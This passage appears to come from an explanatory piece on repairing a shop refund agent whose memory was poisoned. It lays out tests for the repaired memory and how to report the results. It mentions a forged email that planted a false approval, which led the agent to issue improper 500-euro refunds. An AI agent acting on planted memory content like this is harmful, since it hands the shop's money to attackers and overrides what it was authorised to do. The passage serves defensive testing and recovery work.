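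| Effects elsewhere | Two improper refunds of 500 euros, one of them recovered |
| Tests | The requests used, the results and the period they covered |

The report's entry on good memories matters because losing them was the main cause of failure in MemSecBench. People should also be able to challenge the report. For example, a customer who notices that the agent still has her order wrong should be able to have the repair reopened.

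The shop can test the repaired memory in an isolated copy of the agent:

1. Compare the memory before and after the repair. Every note that isn't on the repair list should have the same hash as before. Checking all 4,787 takes a computer seconds, so there is no need to rely on a sample. A person should read the recomputed items.
2. Repeat the requests that led to improper refunds, along with differently worded versions.
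3. Confirm that the agent can't retrieve anything marked as withdrawn, using each route by which it reads its memory.
4. Repeat the approval tests, in case the repair has damaged something unrelated.
5. Let the copy resume learning, then repeat the earlier tests.

Chen and colleagues emphasise the last test because a clean result straight after a repair shows only that the bad memory is inactive at that moment. A missed copy in another agent's memory could return with the next weekly summary, or the refund agent could read the forged email again. The shop could run the test copy through a week of recorded requests, including the job that writes the summary. If the false approval doesn't return, the report should say only that it did not reappear while the agent saved 1,400 notes, because it could still return later.
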